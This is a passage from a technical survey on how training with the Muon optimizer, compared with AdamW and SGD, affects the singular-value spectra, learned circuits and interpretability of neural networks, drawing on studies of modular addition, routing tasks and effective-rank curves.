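*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* avoids this problem by finding a linear map that reproduces the model's computation for one input, then translating that map's singular vectors into tokens. The map includes the later layers but holds only for that input. The method works on Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models.

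### Which directions a task uses

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for the singular directions that GPT-2 Small needs for particular tasks. They froze the model, gave every singular direction of its QK, OV and feed-forward matrices a mask value between 0 and 1, and trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original while pushing as many values as possible towards zero. In the OV and feed-forward matrices, masking a direction replaces its output with the output from a corrupted prompt, a slightly altered version of the original prompt with a different right answer. A direction therefore keeps a high mask value only if it helps to tell the two prompts apart.

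| Task | Directions masked out | Accuracy, masked / full model | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object identification | 91% | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Gendered pronouns | 97% | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Completing a later year | 95% | not applicable | 0.33 |

The learned selections preserved the model's behavior much better than random selections or selections of the directions with the largest singular values. The low score on the third task is less serious than it looks because many different years are correct answers.

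The pronoun task shows that a token list alone can mislead. One OV direction in layer 11 has the top tokens "herself", "Her" and "her" and a singular value of 22.07, more than twice that of any other gender-related direction the paper lists. Its average activation is 0.76 on masculine prompts and 0.77 on feminine ones, so it can't help the model choose a pronoun, even though its token list makes it look like the model's main feminine direction. Its mask value is close to zero. A direction in layer 10 with a similar list and a singular value of 9.15 averages −0.27 on masculine prompts and 0.65 on feminine ones, and the mask keeps it.

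Ahmad and colleagues then replaced the activations of the gender-related directions with their averages for the opposite gender. This flipped 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she" but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". Also multiplying the singular values by five flipped all the "she" predictions. At that strength, the edit adds large multiples of pronoun directions straight to the final residual stream, so the predictions should be expected to change. The unamplified edit is the better test, and it works well only for changing "he" to "she".

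As with ACC++, mixed singular vectors would make the task appear to need more directions. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the singular vectors fixed restricts what their masks can select. They trained the masks with AdamW, and GPT-2 itself predates Muon.

Their work extends a 2024 study by Merullo and colleagues, who found that attention heads communicate through particular singular directions, defined by the sending head's value matrix. One head writes along a direction that a later head reads, so the channel doesn't depend on the vocabulary. Because it still depends on the basis, nearly equal singular values in the sending head could split a signal between two directions.

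### Concepts in an image model

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, applied the idea to CLIP, which maps images and text into a shared space. They decomposed the OV matrices in the last four layers of an image encoder into a total of 4,096 singular directions and described each output direction with concepts from a large dictionary. The concepts for the first direction of one head were shades of red, and those for the first direction of another were winter scenes.

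They compared three ways of choosing the concepts. The simplest takes the concepts nearest to the direction, as a token list does. These sets were highly coherent but reconstructed the direction poorly, even with 50 concepts. A second method chooses each new concept to explain what the earlier ones left out. It reconstructs the direction much better, but often with unrelated concepts. Their own method also favors concepts similar to those already chosen, and falls between the other two. This preference partly builds in coherence, so a language model's coherence ratings are weak evidence about the directions themselves. The result for the nearest concepts matters more here, because it shows that a coherent list can leave out much of what a direction contains.

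Their edits provide better evidence. They deleted the singular directions whose concepts described backgrounds and tested the model on birds photographed against misleading backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 47.9% to 70.6%. Deleting the same number of random singular directions lowered it to 45.1%, and an earlier method that deletes whole heads reached 68.0%. Edits for other purposes had much smaller effects, such as gains of 0.3 to 1.0 points on three classification tasks.

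The random control shows that the concept labels identify useful directions. It doesn't show that the SVD basis was necessary, because the random deletions also used singular directions. To test that, one could rotate each head's basis, label the rotated directions and delete those that describe backgrounds. The edit would still work if the rotation mixed background directions only with each other, because deleting all of them removes the same subspace in any basis. It would fail if the rotation mixed background directions with directions for the birds.

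This CLIP model also predates Muon, and results from vision may not carry over to language. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) reports that stable rank collapsed under AdamW in a small language model trained on Shakespeare but not in a small vision transformer, while Muon preserved it in both. If larger models behave the same way, switching from AdamW to Muon would change the spectra of a vision model less than those of a language model.

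### Themes in the unembedding itself

A token list also depends on the unembedding matrix, which has its own spectrum. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) decomposes this matrix in GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The singular vectors on its vocabulary side assign a score to every token, so they need no further projection. The first direction in GPT-OSS-120B corresponds to punctuation and common words, and later ones include software engineering terms. Gemma's most coherent directions contain English words in pre-nineteenth-century spelling.

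These spectra can distort the token lists of other matrices. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the unembedding's first singular value is 135 and its second is 23. A vector whose cosine with the first singular direction is only 0.17 therefore gets token scores from that direction as large as it would get from perfect alignment with the second. Something similar may explain why the token lists for so many top directions in GPT-2 heads contain only common words.

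Qwen also seems at first to show mixing. Apart from the largest, its top 20 singular values are close together, and most of the corresponding directions have top tokens from unrelated languages and subjects. Miyashita attributes this to broad, lightly curated training data, but nearly equal singular values could produce the same lists. Results from the other two models don't show which explanation is right. Coherence here is the average cosine between the unembedding rows of a direction's top 20 tokens.

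| Model | Average drop between successive singular values, 2nd to 20th | Mean coherence, top 30 directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.5% | 0.39 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.4% | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.6% | 0.25 |

GPT-OSS-120B has wider relative gaps than Qwen but a lower coherence score. The models also differ in size, vocabulary and training data, any of which could affect the score more than the gaps do.

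Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B came out before Muon. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025, after Muon was available, but Miyashita doesn't identify the model's optimizer. Even if OpenAI did use Muon, it probably trained the unembedding with AdamW, as most developers do, so the result would reveal little about Muon.

### What Muon could change

None of these studies covers a model whose developers report using Muon, so what follows is linear algebra and conjecture. The simplest effect is that the top directions cover less of a matrix when its singular values are closer to equal. In the GPT-2-medium head discussed earlier, the singular values decay roughly exponentially from about 10 to 0.6, so the first ten of its 64 directions hold about 59% of the energy. If the values fell only to 3, the first ten would hold 35%, and if all the values were equal, they would hold 16%. With the decay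 to 3, the gap between the first two singular values would also be less than half as wide as in the GPT-2-medium head.

Reading only the top directions misses some of what existing models have learned. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares the weights of pretrained transformers with random matrices and finds clear signs of learning among the smallest singular values as well as the largest. Muon could cause models to store more outside the top directions, including rare facts.

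Equal singular values would also make the token lists arbitrary. Suppose two directions share a singular value and give three tokens the scores in the first two columns below. The next two columns show the scores after rotating both directions by 45 degrees, which gives an equally valid SVD of the same OV matrix.

| Token | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Rotated 1 | Rotated 2 | Length of projection onto the plane |
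| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| newspaper | 6 | 0 | 4.2 | −4.2 | 6.0 |
| Twitter | 0 | 6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| media | 5 | 5 | 7.1 | 0 | 7.1 |

Before the rotation, someone might label one direction "the press" and the other "social media". Afterwards, they might label one "media in general" and the other "new media versus old". As in the capitals example, a judge could rate both pairs of lists equally coherent. A Muon-trained model could therefore have as many interpretable lists as an AdamW-trained one, even if its individual directions were arbitrary. Detecting this would require comparing those directions with rotated ones.

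The last column is the same for either basis. It measures how strongly the plane as a whole relates to each token, and ranking tokens by it gives a list that rotation can't change. For an entire head, a researcher can use the length of Mᵀw_t, which equals

√(σ₁²(u₁·w_t)² + σ₂²(u₂·w_t)² + …)

This is the most the head could change token t's score, before the final normalization, for a unit-norm input. It depends only on M, so it is equally well defined for models trained with Muon and with AdamW.

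The full token-to-token map doesn't depend on the basis either. If e_s is the embedding of token s, the head directly adds w_tᵀMe_s to the score of token t when it attends to s. For GPT-2, the map has about 2.5 billion entries per head, but one can pick a few source tokens and list the outputs they promote most. In later layers, a token's vector contains much more than its embedding, so recorded activations are a better input than e_s.

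Feed-forward output matrices usually have full rank, so the subspace they write to is the entire residual stream, and projecting tokens onto it reveals nothing. A group of top singular directions is informative only if it ends at a clear gap in the spectrum. Individual neurons are an alternative, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately and so fixes the basis. A neuron's token list comes from projecting its column of the output matrix onto the vocabulary, so it doesn't depend on how the singular vectors rotate. However, the 2022 researchers found no clear theme for most neurons in GPT-2, which is why they turned to singular directions.

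A comparison between Muon and AdamW would have to separate the effect of a flatter spectrum from the effect of a better model. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (Goyal and Ramkumar, 2026) may offer a way to do this, using variants of Muon that orthogonalize only the part of the momentum with singular values above or below a threshold. The variant that orthogonalized everything except the few largest singular values nearly matched Muon's loss. Shrinking those largest values kept the weights' spectrum flat, but it wasn't the source of the improvement in loss.

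A researcher could therefore train one model with full Muon and another with the variant that leaves the largest singular values unchanged. The two should reach similar losses with differently shaped spectra. If singular directions scored far above their rotated baseline in the variant but only slightly above it in the Muon model, the flatter spectrum would be the likely cause. If the margins were the same, the flattening would be too mild to matter for these readings. The first result would also give developers who want interpretable singular directions a reason to prefer the variant, since its loss should be close to full Muon's.

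## Whether Muon learns a different internal solution in small, well-understood tasks

A Muon-trained model with a flatter spectrum might run the same algorithm as an AdamW-trained one, along directions that SVD can't separate, or it might run a different algorithm. A method that finds the right subspace would recover the familiar circuit only in the first case. The two cases are hard to tell apart in a language model because nobody knows the complete algorithm behind most of its abilities, so several groups have compared optimizers on small tasks, some of which have known solutions. Muon changes what networks learn on these tasks, but its clearest failures to generalize are relative to plain gradient descent, and AdamW seems to share some of them.

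### Modular addition and its Fourier circuit

In modular addition, a network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Networks trained on a fraction of the pairs often *grok*, meaning they memorize the training pairs early but start to get unseen pairs right only much later.

The known solution represents numbers as waves. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, describe it in a two-layer network with 512 neurons, which they trained with AdamW for p = 23. As the input number runs from 0 to 22, each neuron's input weights follow a cosine of a single frequency k. Its output weights follow a cosine of the same frequency with twice the phase. Together, the neurons of frequency k give each candidate answer c a score that contains the term

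cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

and their phases spread evenly around the circle, so most of the unwanted terms cancel. The cosine equals one when c is the right answer. With a single frequency and p = 113, some wrong answer always scores 0.998, which leaves almost no margin. Several frequencies together work much better, because only the right answer scores one on all of them.

Transformers can solve the task with few frequencies. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), a transformer's embedding held 98.5% of its Fourier energy in five frequencies after grokking.

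Even this textbook circuit doesn't suit SVD perfectly. Each frequency needs a cosine direction and a sine direction, and if the two are equally strong, their singular values are equal. The SVD can then return the two waves shifted by any common phase, so only the plane they span is meaningful.

### Grokking with Muon and with AdamW

In *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, Wang (2026) trained a one-layer, four-head transformer on 40% of the input pairs for addition modulo 97. Wang switched Muon's orthogonalization and its shape-dependent scaling on and off separately. (This Wang is not the first author of the associative-memory study.)

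| Update rule for the hidden matrices | Steps to 95% test accuracy | Top singular value at that point | Fourier concentration of the embedding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muon | 1,856 | 5.5 | 0.022 |
| Orthogonalization only | 1,744 | 6.2 | 0.025 |
| Shape scaling only | 3,088 | 11.0 | no figure |
| AdamW | 2,372 | 15.9 | 0.085 |

Orthogonalization accounts for nearly all of the difference in every column. The concentration also depends on how thoroughly Muon orthogonalizes. With one Newton–Schulz iteration instead of five, the update's singular values were much less even, and the concentration rose to 0.069, most of the way to AdamW's value. The speedup is less general, since full Muon was slower than AdamW on subtraction, taking 8,925 steps compared with 5,850.

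Wang concludes that Muon finds a solution with a smaller norm and widely spread frequencies instead of AdamW's sparse circuit. The top singular value supports the claim about the norm, but it does not indicate whether the spectrum is flatter, because scaling a matrix changes its top singular value without changing how flat its spectrum is.

The Fourier measure is harder to interpret. If it is the usual sum of squared energy shares, 48 equally strong frequencies would give 0.021, so the Muon model's embedding spreads its energy almost equally across frequencies. A random embedding would do the same, but so would the embedding of a network that uses the Fourier algorithm with many frequencies at once, like the one He and colleagues studied, whose neurons together cover all 11 frequencies. Wang acknowledges that the measure is a coarse substitute for examining individual neurons. AdamW's embedding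 isn't very sparse by this measure either, since an embedding with 98.5% of its energy in five frequencies would score at least 0.19.

AdamW trained the embedding in every run, including the Muon runs. The even spectrum is therefore an indirect effect of training the hidden matrices with Muon. Wang does not report Fourier measurements of those matrices.

To check that Muon hadn't left the random embedding in place, Wang measured how far the embedding moved. The distance was about 99% of its initial norm under both optimizers (99.4% under Muon). But shrinking the initial embedding to 0.6% of its size would also give a distance of 99.4%, and would preserve its random spectrum exactly. The cosine between the initial and final embeddings would help rule this out. The study also covers only one architecture, at one size, on one family of tasks.

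### A filter that supplies the answer

Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026) avoid some of these problems in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* by measuring the vector that reaches the output layer. They trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the pairs for p = 113, again with AdamW on the embeddings and the output layer. They then ran each network on all 12,769 pairs and took a Fourier transform of the resulting vectors over both a and b. This splits the vectors into 6,384 possible waves, of which 56 depend only on the sum a + b.

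Networks trained with AdamW used about 5 waves on average, and those trained with Muon used about 326, counted with the same entropy formula as effective rank. A network that used every frequency of the Fourier circuit evenly would have a count of only 56. The 56 sum waves held 91% of the energy (leaving out the constant part) under AdamW and 28% under Muon. Muon's networks must therefore represent much that the sum alone doesn't determine.

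When Janati and colleagues removed both the normalization and the orthogonalization from Muon, the count fell to about 4. This points to Muon's update rule as the cause, but the altered optimizer also needed a learning rate of at least 0.3 on the hidden matrices, against 0.03 for the selected Muon setting. Weight decay scales with the learning rate, so with the same decay coefficient the decay was at least ten times as strong per step. Stronger decay could explain part of the drop, because He and colleagues found that weight decay prunes a grokking network down to a sparse set of frequencies.

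Next, Janati and colleagues kept only the sum waves and the constant part, and passed the result to each network's own output layer. Accuracy was exactly 100% at all 43 checkpoints that had solved the task, whichever optimizer had trained them. Removing the sum waves instead brought accuracy close to chance. These results suggest but do not establish that the Muon networks contain AdamW's circuit along with a lot of structure the task doesn't need.

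That conclusion doesn't follow, because the filter itself uses the structure of the task. If h(a, b) is the network's vector for a pair, keeping only the sum waves and the constant part replaces it with

(1/p)·[h(a, b) + h(a + 1, b − 1) + … + h(a + p − 1, b − p + 1)]

with all numbers taken modulo p. Every pair in this average has the same sum, so the filter pools the network's responses to all inputs with the same right answer.

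To show how much filtering helps, Janati and colleagues built a lookup table that stores the correct answers to the 3,830 training pairs and outputs zero for everything else. On the 8,939 unseen pairs, the table is right about 0.9% of the time, which is chance, but after filtering it is right every time. Each sum has 113 pairs, about 34 of them in the training set, so averaging over all 113 gives the right answer a score of about 0.30 (34/113) and every other answer a score of zero.

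The Muon networks answer unseen pairs correctly without a filter, so they are not lookup tables. The control shows only that passing the filter can't identify the algorithm they use. Counting how many of the strongest waves a network needs can't identify the algorithm either. AdamW's networks needed a median of 3 to reach 95% accuracy and Muon's needed 12.5, but a second lookup table, with rescaled entries, needs only one. A better test might be to filter the embeddings to a few frequencies before running the network, because each output would then come from a single pair and the filter couldn't pool stored answers. The same caution applies to language models whenever a researcher averages activations over prompts that share an answer.

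The paper is mainly about the loss of accuracy that often follows grokking. All nine Muon configurations in the main sweep eventually lost accuracy, as did four of the seven AdamW configurations that had grokked. This instability doesn't explain the spread of waves, because freezing the embeddings and output layer after grokking prevented the collapses and left the count at about 344. A spectrum can also reveal little about behavior. In one collapse, test accuracy fell from 100% to 19% within ten training steps, while the distribution of energy over the sum waves kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the distribution before the collapse.

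### Learning directions one by one or together

Modular addition shows that the final representations differ, but not why. The theory of Dragutinović and colleagues for linear networks, discussed earlier, suggests a reason: from a start near zero, gradient descent learns singular directions one by one, and orthogonalized descent learns them together. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, write this as two equations for a singular value θ of the network's overall matrix, whose target is λ:

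gradient descent: dθ/dt = θ(λ − θ)

orthogonalized descent: dθ/dt = √θ until θ reaches λ

Under gradient descent, a direction's growth rate depends on its target. For example, if two directions have targets of 9 and 4 and both start at 0.001, the weaker one has reached only 1.4% of its target when the stronger one is halfway to its own. Under orthogonalized descent, both grow at the same rate until the weaker one reaches its target. By then, the stronger one has reached 44% of its target.

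Muon and gradient descent can follow different training paths to the same solution. Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, studied a product of two trained matrices that has to match a fixed target. From a very small initialization, Muon without momentum and gradient descent both reach a solution in which the two factors are equally strong. Because the target specifies the whole product, the order of learning can't change the final function, but it can when several functions fit the training data.

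Dragutinović and colleagues built such a case, the *routing task*. A linear network has seven input domains and seven output domains, each with its own layer, and a shared 64 × 64 matrix in the middle. Each input domain represents the numbers 1 to 4 with its own set of vectors, and the network must map each number to the same output vector in every domain. Training covers only 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output domain. A network that finds the common rule also gets the other 35 right, but the shared matrix is large enough to memorize the 14.

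Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) found the common rule and learned a shared matrix with a rank of about 4, the number of dimensions the task needs. Spectral GD, which is Muon with exact orthogonalization and no momentum, fitted the 14 training combinations just as well but failed on the unseen ones, and its matrix had a much higher effective rank. The results differ because SGD learns shared directions before it memorizes individual combinations. A direction that serves many combinations receives a larger gradient, an advantage that orthogonalization removes.

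This is the clearest example of a higher-rank matrix occurring alongside a different learned function. The two networks give different answers to the same inputs, so the difference can't be explained by the choice of singular vectors. However, the routing network has no nonlinearities, and the comparison is with SGD, which developers don't use for large language models.

Spectral GD also differs slightly from Muon. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) reports that, in linear classification, Muon loses the bias of exact orthogonalization when it uses a finite number of Newton–Schulz rounds and a small positive constant for numerical stability. With enough training on separable data, it converges to the classifier with the largest margin relative to the Frobenius norm of the weights, as gradient descent does. This is probably because the iteration multiplies very small singular values by a nearly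 constant factor, so the singular values of a tiny gradient keep their relative sizes. The result covers only full-batch training of linear models.

Jacobs and Burkholz show that noise in the gradient can also bring back one-by-one learning. Orthogonalization reduces each singular direction's gradient to its sign, so if the true gradients in two directions are 2 and 1, both steps have size one. If the gradients also contain random noise with a standard deviation of 10, the sign is often wrong, and the average steps are 0.16 and 0.08, which restores the ratio of two to one. With enough noise, Muon's average step is nearly proportional to the gradient.

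Smaller batches give noisier gradients, so they should produce lower-rank solutions. Jacobs and Burkholz confirmed this in a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet, where the effective rank of the query-key (QK) product rose by about 42% from the smallest to the largest batch. In a 162-million-parameter Llama model, however, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by at most 0.6%. Spectral GD also failed the routing task while training on small batches. Batch size is still worth matching when comparing QK spectra, but there is little evidence so far that it matters much in language models.

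### Attention heads

A similar theoretical result exists for attention. Dragutinović and colleagues analyzed a single attention layer without the softmax, in which each head's query and key weights have rank one. Gradient descent activates one head at a time, while orthogonalized gradient descent trains them all together. In a simulation with 20 heads and a task that needs two, gradient descent activated two and the orthogonalized version activated all 20.

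Dragutinović and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer with two softmax heads per layer to count in circles from 1 to 8. Each sequence moves by a fixed skip, so a skip of 2 gives 2, 4, 6, 8, 2. Training included skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test was a skip of −2. The SGD-trained model predicted the unseen skip nearly as well as a skip of 2 and relied mostly on one head. The Muon-trained model predicted the unseen skip poorly and used both heads about equally. The researchers suspect that it handled related skips in separate heads, so it had no common rule to extend to the new skip.

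If so, a function that one head performs in an SGD-trained model could be split across several heads in a Muon-trained model. Decomposing each head separately would then give only partial circuits, even if the singular values were well separated.

The follow-up experiments weaken the case that the problem is specific to Muon. Adam and AdamW also failed on the unseen skip. SGD lost its advantage when Dragutinović and colleagues switched to cross-entropy loss, added layer normalization or added feed-forward layers, all of which language models normally use. Neither more weight decay nor introducing the skips gradually helped Muon. AdamW did better when the heads' weights became trainable one part at a time, which supports the idea that the order of learning matters, but the result depended heavily on the learning rate.

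### Features that transfer better

Muon looks worse than SGD on the toy tasks, but results from larger models are more favorable. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, trained two image classifiers on ImageNet and two GPT-2-style models (124 and 354 million parameters) on web text. They then corrupted the images with noise, blur and similar distortions, and the text with typing errors. The models trained with Muon had the best average performance in all four cases.

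Muon's features also transferred at least as well as Adam's. With the image models frozen and only a new linear classifier trained on top, Muon matched or beat both Adam and SGD in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Language models pretrained with Muon had lower perplexity than those pretrained with Adam after fine-tuning on each of three instruction datasets, even though all of them were fine-tuned with Adam.

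Their hidden states were more varied too. Averaged over layers, the effective rank of GPT-2's activations was 16.00 with Muon and 11.12 with Adam. In the vision transformer, it was 6.88 with Muon, 3.39 with SGD and 1.86 with Adam. These figures are better evidence that the models use the extra directions than weight spectra are, because they describe activations on real inputs.

Ruan and colleagues offer a simple theory of how that could help. Suppose each class has one feature it shares with related classes, such as being a dog, and one of its own, such as being a beagle. They prove that in a one-layer model with such features, Muon gives the two kinds of feature more balanced strengths. At the same training loss, the correct class then outscores the others by a wider margin than with Adam.

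The experiments compared models at equal training budget rather than equal loss. Muon usually trains faster, so its models may have been better overall, and better models tend to be more robust and transfer better. A comparison at equal loss would show whether the features themselves are responsible for the better robustness and transfer.

These results are consistent with those from the routing task, because the studies test different abilities. A new classifier benefits from a choice of many distinct features. The routing task requires the network to treat several inputs as the same, and extra directions make it easier to represent those inputs separately instead.

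Even within one task, which optimizer does better can depend on the data. Dragutinović and colleagues trained image classifiers on handwritten digits with one extra bright pixel, whose position also indicated the correct label. When the digit and the pixel indicated different labels, the SGD-trained model mostly followed the digit and the Muon-trained model mostly followed the pixel. With a brighter pixel, the Muon-trained model relied on it less than the SGD-trained model did. A linear classifier could recover both the digit and the pixel's position from the last hidden layer of either model. Both had learned the same two features but at different strengths, so any method that ranks features by strength would describe the models differently.

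Not all optimizers that treat weights as matrices spread representations out, so the result for Muon shouldn't be extended to the whole family. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on three versions of a digit task, one after another. Shampoo, a matrix-based optimizer, gave hidden representations of lower effective rank than SGD or AdamW did.

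### Consequences for reading language models

Interpretability researchers mostly need to know how Muon compares with AdamW, not with SGD. The small tasks provide good evidence that the two optimizers can produce different internal representations, but little evidence that Muon generalizes worse than AdamW. In modular addition, networks trained with either optimizer learned to answer unseen pairs, and in the counting task, networks trained with either one failed on the unseen skip. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that a Muon-trained language model has lost shared structure that an AdamW-trained one has.

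A circuit found in an AdamW-trained model is an unreliable guide to a Muon-trained one. The Muon-trained model may implement the same function with more frequencies or more heads, or with the same features in a different order of strength. If the singular directions found in the AdamW-trained model are missing, a researcher should look for the function in larger subspaces and across several heads before concluding that the model solves the task differently.

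To compare the optimizers without relying on singular vectors, a researcher could train a matched pair of language models on synthetic facts that follow a common rule, in the style of the routing task, and test them on combinations withheld from training. If only one model extends the rule to those combinations, the two have learned different functions. If both do, they could still use different algorithms. Swapping the activations in a candidate subspace between two prompts, separately in each model, would help determine whether their algorithms differ. If the same kind of swap changes both models' answers in the same way, the Muon-trained model probably represents the same variables as the other, and the remaining problem is to find readable directions for them.

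## Reading effective-rank curves across training checkpoints

A rank curve plots the effective or stable rank of a weight matrix at successive checkpoints. It takes little compute and needs no input data. It depends only on the singular values, so it isn't affected by which singular vectors an SVD routine returns when several values are nearly equal. Researchers have read a falling curve as a sign that a network has found structure in its data or that its weights will compress well, a rank near one as collapse, and a high rank as memorization. They developed these readings on networks trained with SGD, Adam or AdamW, and some don't carry over to Muon.

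### What falling rank has meant

*Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights* (Yunis, Patel and colleagues, 2024) made the broadest case for rank curves. The team first trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition. When trained on 30% of the pairs with strong weight decay, the network grokked, and the rank of its weight matrices dropped at the same time as the validation loss. Without weight decay, the network did not grok and the rank did not drop. When trained on 90% of the pairs, the network generalized without any weight decay, and its weights again became low-rank.

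Effective rank also fell in nearly every matrix of an image classifier trained with SGD and of an image generator, a speech recognizer and a small language model trained with AdamW. Deleting the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the final layer left performance close to that of the full model. In a simple network trained on images, the inner layers had low rank when the labels were correct and much higher rank when the labels were random, which the network could only memorize.

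These curves show trends better than levels. Yunis and colleagues define effective rank as the entropy itself, computed from unsquared singular values, and divide it by the number of singular values. A perfectly flat spectrum then has a value of 0.0068 for a matrix with 1,024 singular values and 0.065 for one with 64, so levels can't be compared between matrices of different sizes.

They also warn that high-rank solutions might generalize too. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) suggests that language modeling may need a kind of memorization that rules out low rank. That would fit Wang and colleagues' results on synthetic biographies, where Muon's flatter weights coincided with much better recall of rare people. So even if high rank in a language model indicates memorization, it need not be a flaw.

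### Explanations that depend on the optimizer

Yunis and colleagues attribute the fall in rank to the larger singular values growing faster than the smaller ones and mattering more for the loss, so that weight decay could remove the small ones without raising the loss much. Muon's updates are about equally strong in all their singular directions, which weakens the case that the larger singular values would also grow faster under Muon.

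*From SGD to Spectra* (Olsen, Fatehmanesh et al., 2025) derives how singular values move under the random noise of SGD. The squared values repel each other as they drift, and settle into a crowded bulk with a long tail of large values. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) predicts the spectra of trained linear networks, but its calculation relies on low-rank gradient updates. Neither theory predicts the spectrum of a Muon-trained network, because the first models SGD and the second does not cover Muon's nearly full-rank updates.

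The argument for compressibility has the same weakness. *Subspace Networks* (2025) reports that the stable rank of the projection matrices in a two-billion-parameter model dropped sharply during training. It proposes that AdamW's weight decay causes this by suppressing directions with negligible gradients, leaving only those with large ones. Muon amplifies most of the negligible directions to full strength, so this argument doesn't explain why its weights may still compress, as Dolatabadi and colleagues found at moderate rates.

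Equal steps can change a rank curve. For example, suppose a matrix has singular values 3, 1 and 1, and Muon's update lies along the matrix's singular directions.

| | Singular values | Stable rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the update | 3, 1, 1 | 1.22 |
| After adding 1 to each | 4, 2, 2 | 1.50 |
| After subtracting 0.5 from each | 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.08 |

Equal steps in all singular values flatten the spectrum when they make the matrix grow and sharpen it when they make the matrix shrink. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* uses the same starting spectrum to show that Muon doesn't always flatten weights. Real updates rarely align this well with the weight matrix's singular directions. Goyal and Ramkumar found that nearly all of each update rotates the singular directions rather than changing the singular values. This is mostly due to the number of dimensions, since only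 about 1/768 of a random update to a 768 × 768 matrix would change the singular values, to first order. Every optimizer they tested exceeded that share.

### Where a curve starts

A rank curve is hard to interpret without knowing its starting value. For a large square matrix of independent Gaussian numbers, the singular values, scaled so that their root-mean-square is one, run from 0 to 2 with density √(4 − s²)/π. The average of s² log s² is then 1/2, so the entropy of the energy shares is log n − 1/2. This gives an effective rank of n·e^(−1/2), or about 0.61n. The stable rank, as before, is about n/4. An orthogonal matrix has the maximum value of n on both measures.

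Other definitions of effective rank give different numbers for the same random matrix. Here n is 1,024.

| Measure | Orthogonal matrix | Random Gaussian matrix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective rank, squared singular values | 1,024 | 621 |
| Effective rank, unsquared singular values | 1,024 | 824 |
| (Σσ)²/Σσ² | 1,024 | 738 |
| Stable rank | 1,024 | 256 |

The starting rank also depends on the matrix's shape. A random 4,096 × 1,024 feed-forward matrix has an effective rank of about 904 and a stable rank of about 455. Because random matrices start below the maximum effective rank, training can raise or lower it. A square matrix that goes from 621 to 750 has a flatter spectrum than a random one, though it is still well below the maximum.

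Many recipes initialize some matrices to zero, so their rank has to grow during training. Goyal and Ramkumar did this for all the output matrices in a 12-layer language model. AdamW heavily reduced the effective rank of the model's weights overall, but the rank of the attention-output projections rose throughout the run and was still rising at the end. In this model, a rising curve under AdamW showed that training was still building up a matrix from zero. Under Muon, the same matrix had little rank left to gain, because Muon can produce an almost full-rank matrix in a single step.

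AdamW's curve also depended on warmup, a gradual increase of the learning rate over the first steps. With warmup, AdamW ended with higher-rank weights and a validation loss of 3.396 instead of 3.468. Muon reached 3.280 without warmup and 3.309 with it. Rank did not always predict loss, since some variants that orthogonalized only the smaller singular values matched Muon's rank but not its loss.

### Language and vision

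*The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* gives the clearest sign that high rank isn't always useful. It compares Muon and AdamW on a small language model and vision transformer. Muon preserved stable rank in both models, while AdamW lost it only in the language model. With three runs per optimizer, Muon reached the lower validation loss on language, but AdamW did better on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images.

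Muon has the higher effective rank in both tasks, but AdamW performs better on the vision task, so preserving rank doesn't guarantee better performance. The vision result doesn't show that images themselves favor AdamW, because the tasks differ in data and objective as well as modality. The paper presents the reversal as directional evidence.

The same paper reports one run per optimizer of a 124-million-parameter model on web text. The attention input projection had an effective rank, defined as (Σσ)²/Σσ², of 58.0 with Muon and 22.2 with AdamW. Its singular values summed to 655.7 and 386.0, which together with the ranks imply total energies (Σσ²) of about 7,400 and 6,700. The two matrices are therefore almost equally large, and Muon's has the higher rank because its energy is spread more evenly across singular directions. If the runs used GPT-2's standard initialization, the initial matrix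 had an energy of only about 700, so Muon's higher rank isn't just left over from initialization.

Comparing these levels with those in another study would be misleading. Liu, Wang and Zhang's GPT-2-small models have the same width, and their average singular sparsity converts to about 588 for Muon and 538 for AdamW on this measure. Their AdamW figure is about nine times the Muon figure here, but the gap is weak evidence about either optimizer because the averages cover different sets of matrices and the training recipes differ.

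Muon's higher ranks also appear outside transformers. Stupariu and Manolache (2026), in *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, trained three networks to recognize three-dimensional objects from sets of points. Muon gave higher stable and effective ranks than Adam in most layers of all three networks, and in every layer of EGNN, a network with spatial symmetries such as rotation built into its design. EGNN's accuracy was 82.1% with Muon and 76.9% with Adam.

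The analysis covers only trained checkpoints, so its results can't show whether Muon preserved the initial rank or rebuilt it later. The paper also makes no causal claim about accuracy. Tuning the learning rate and weight decay separately for each optimizer made the accuracy comparison fair, but those settings may also have contributed to the difference in rank.

### Weight decay, learning rate and initialization

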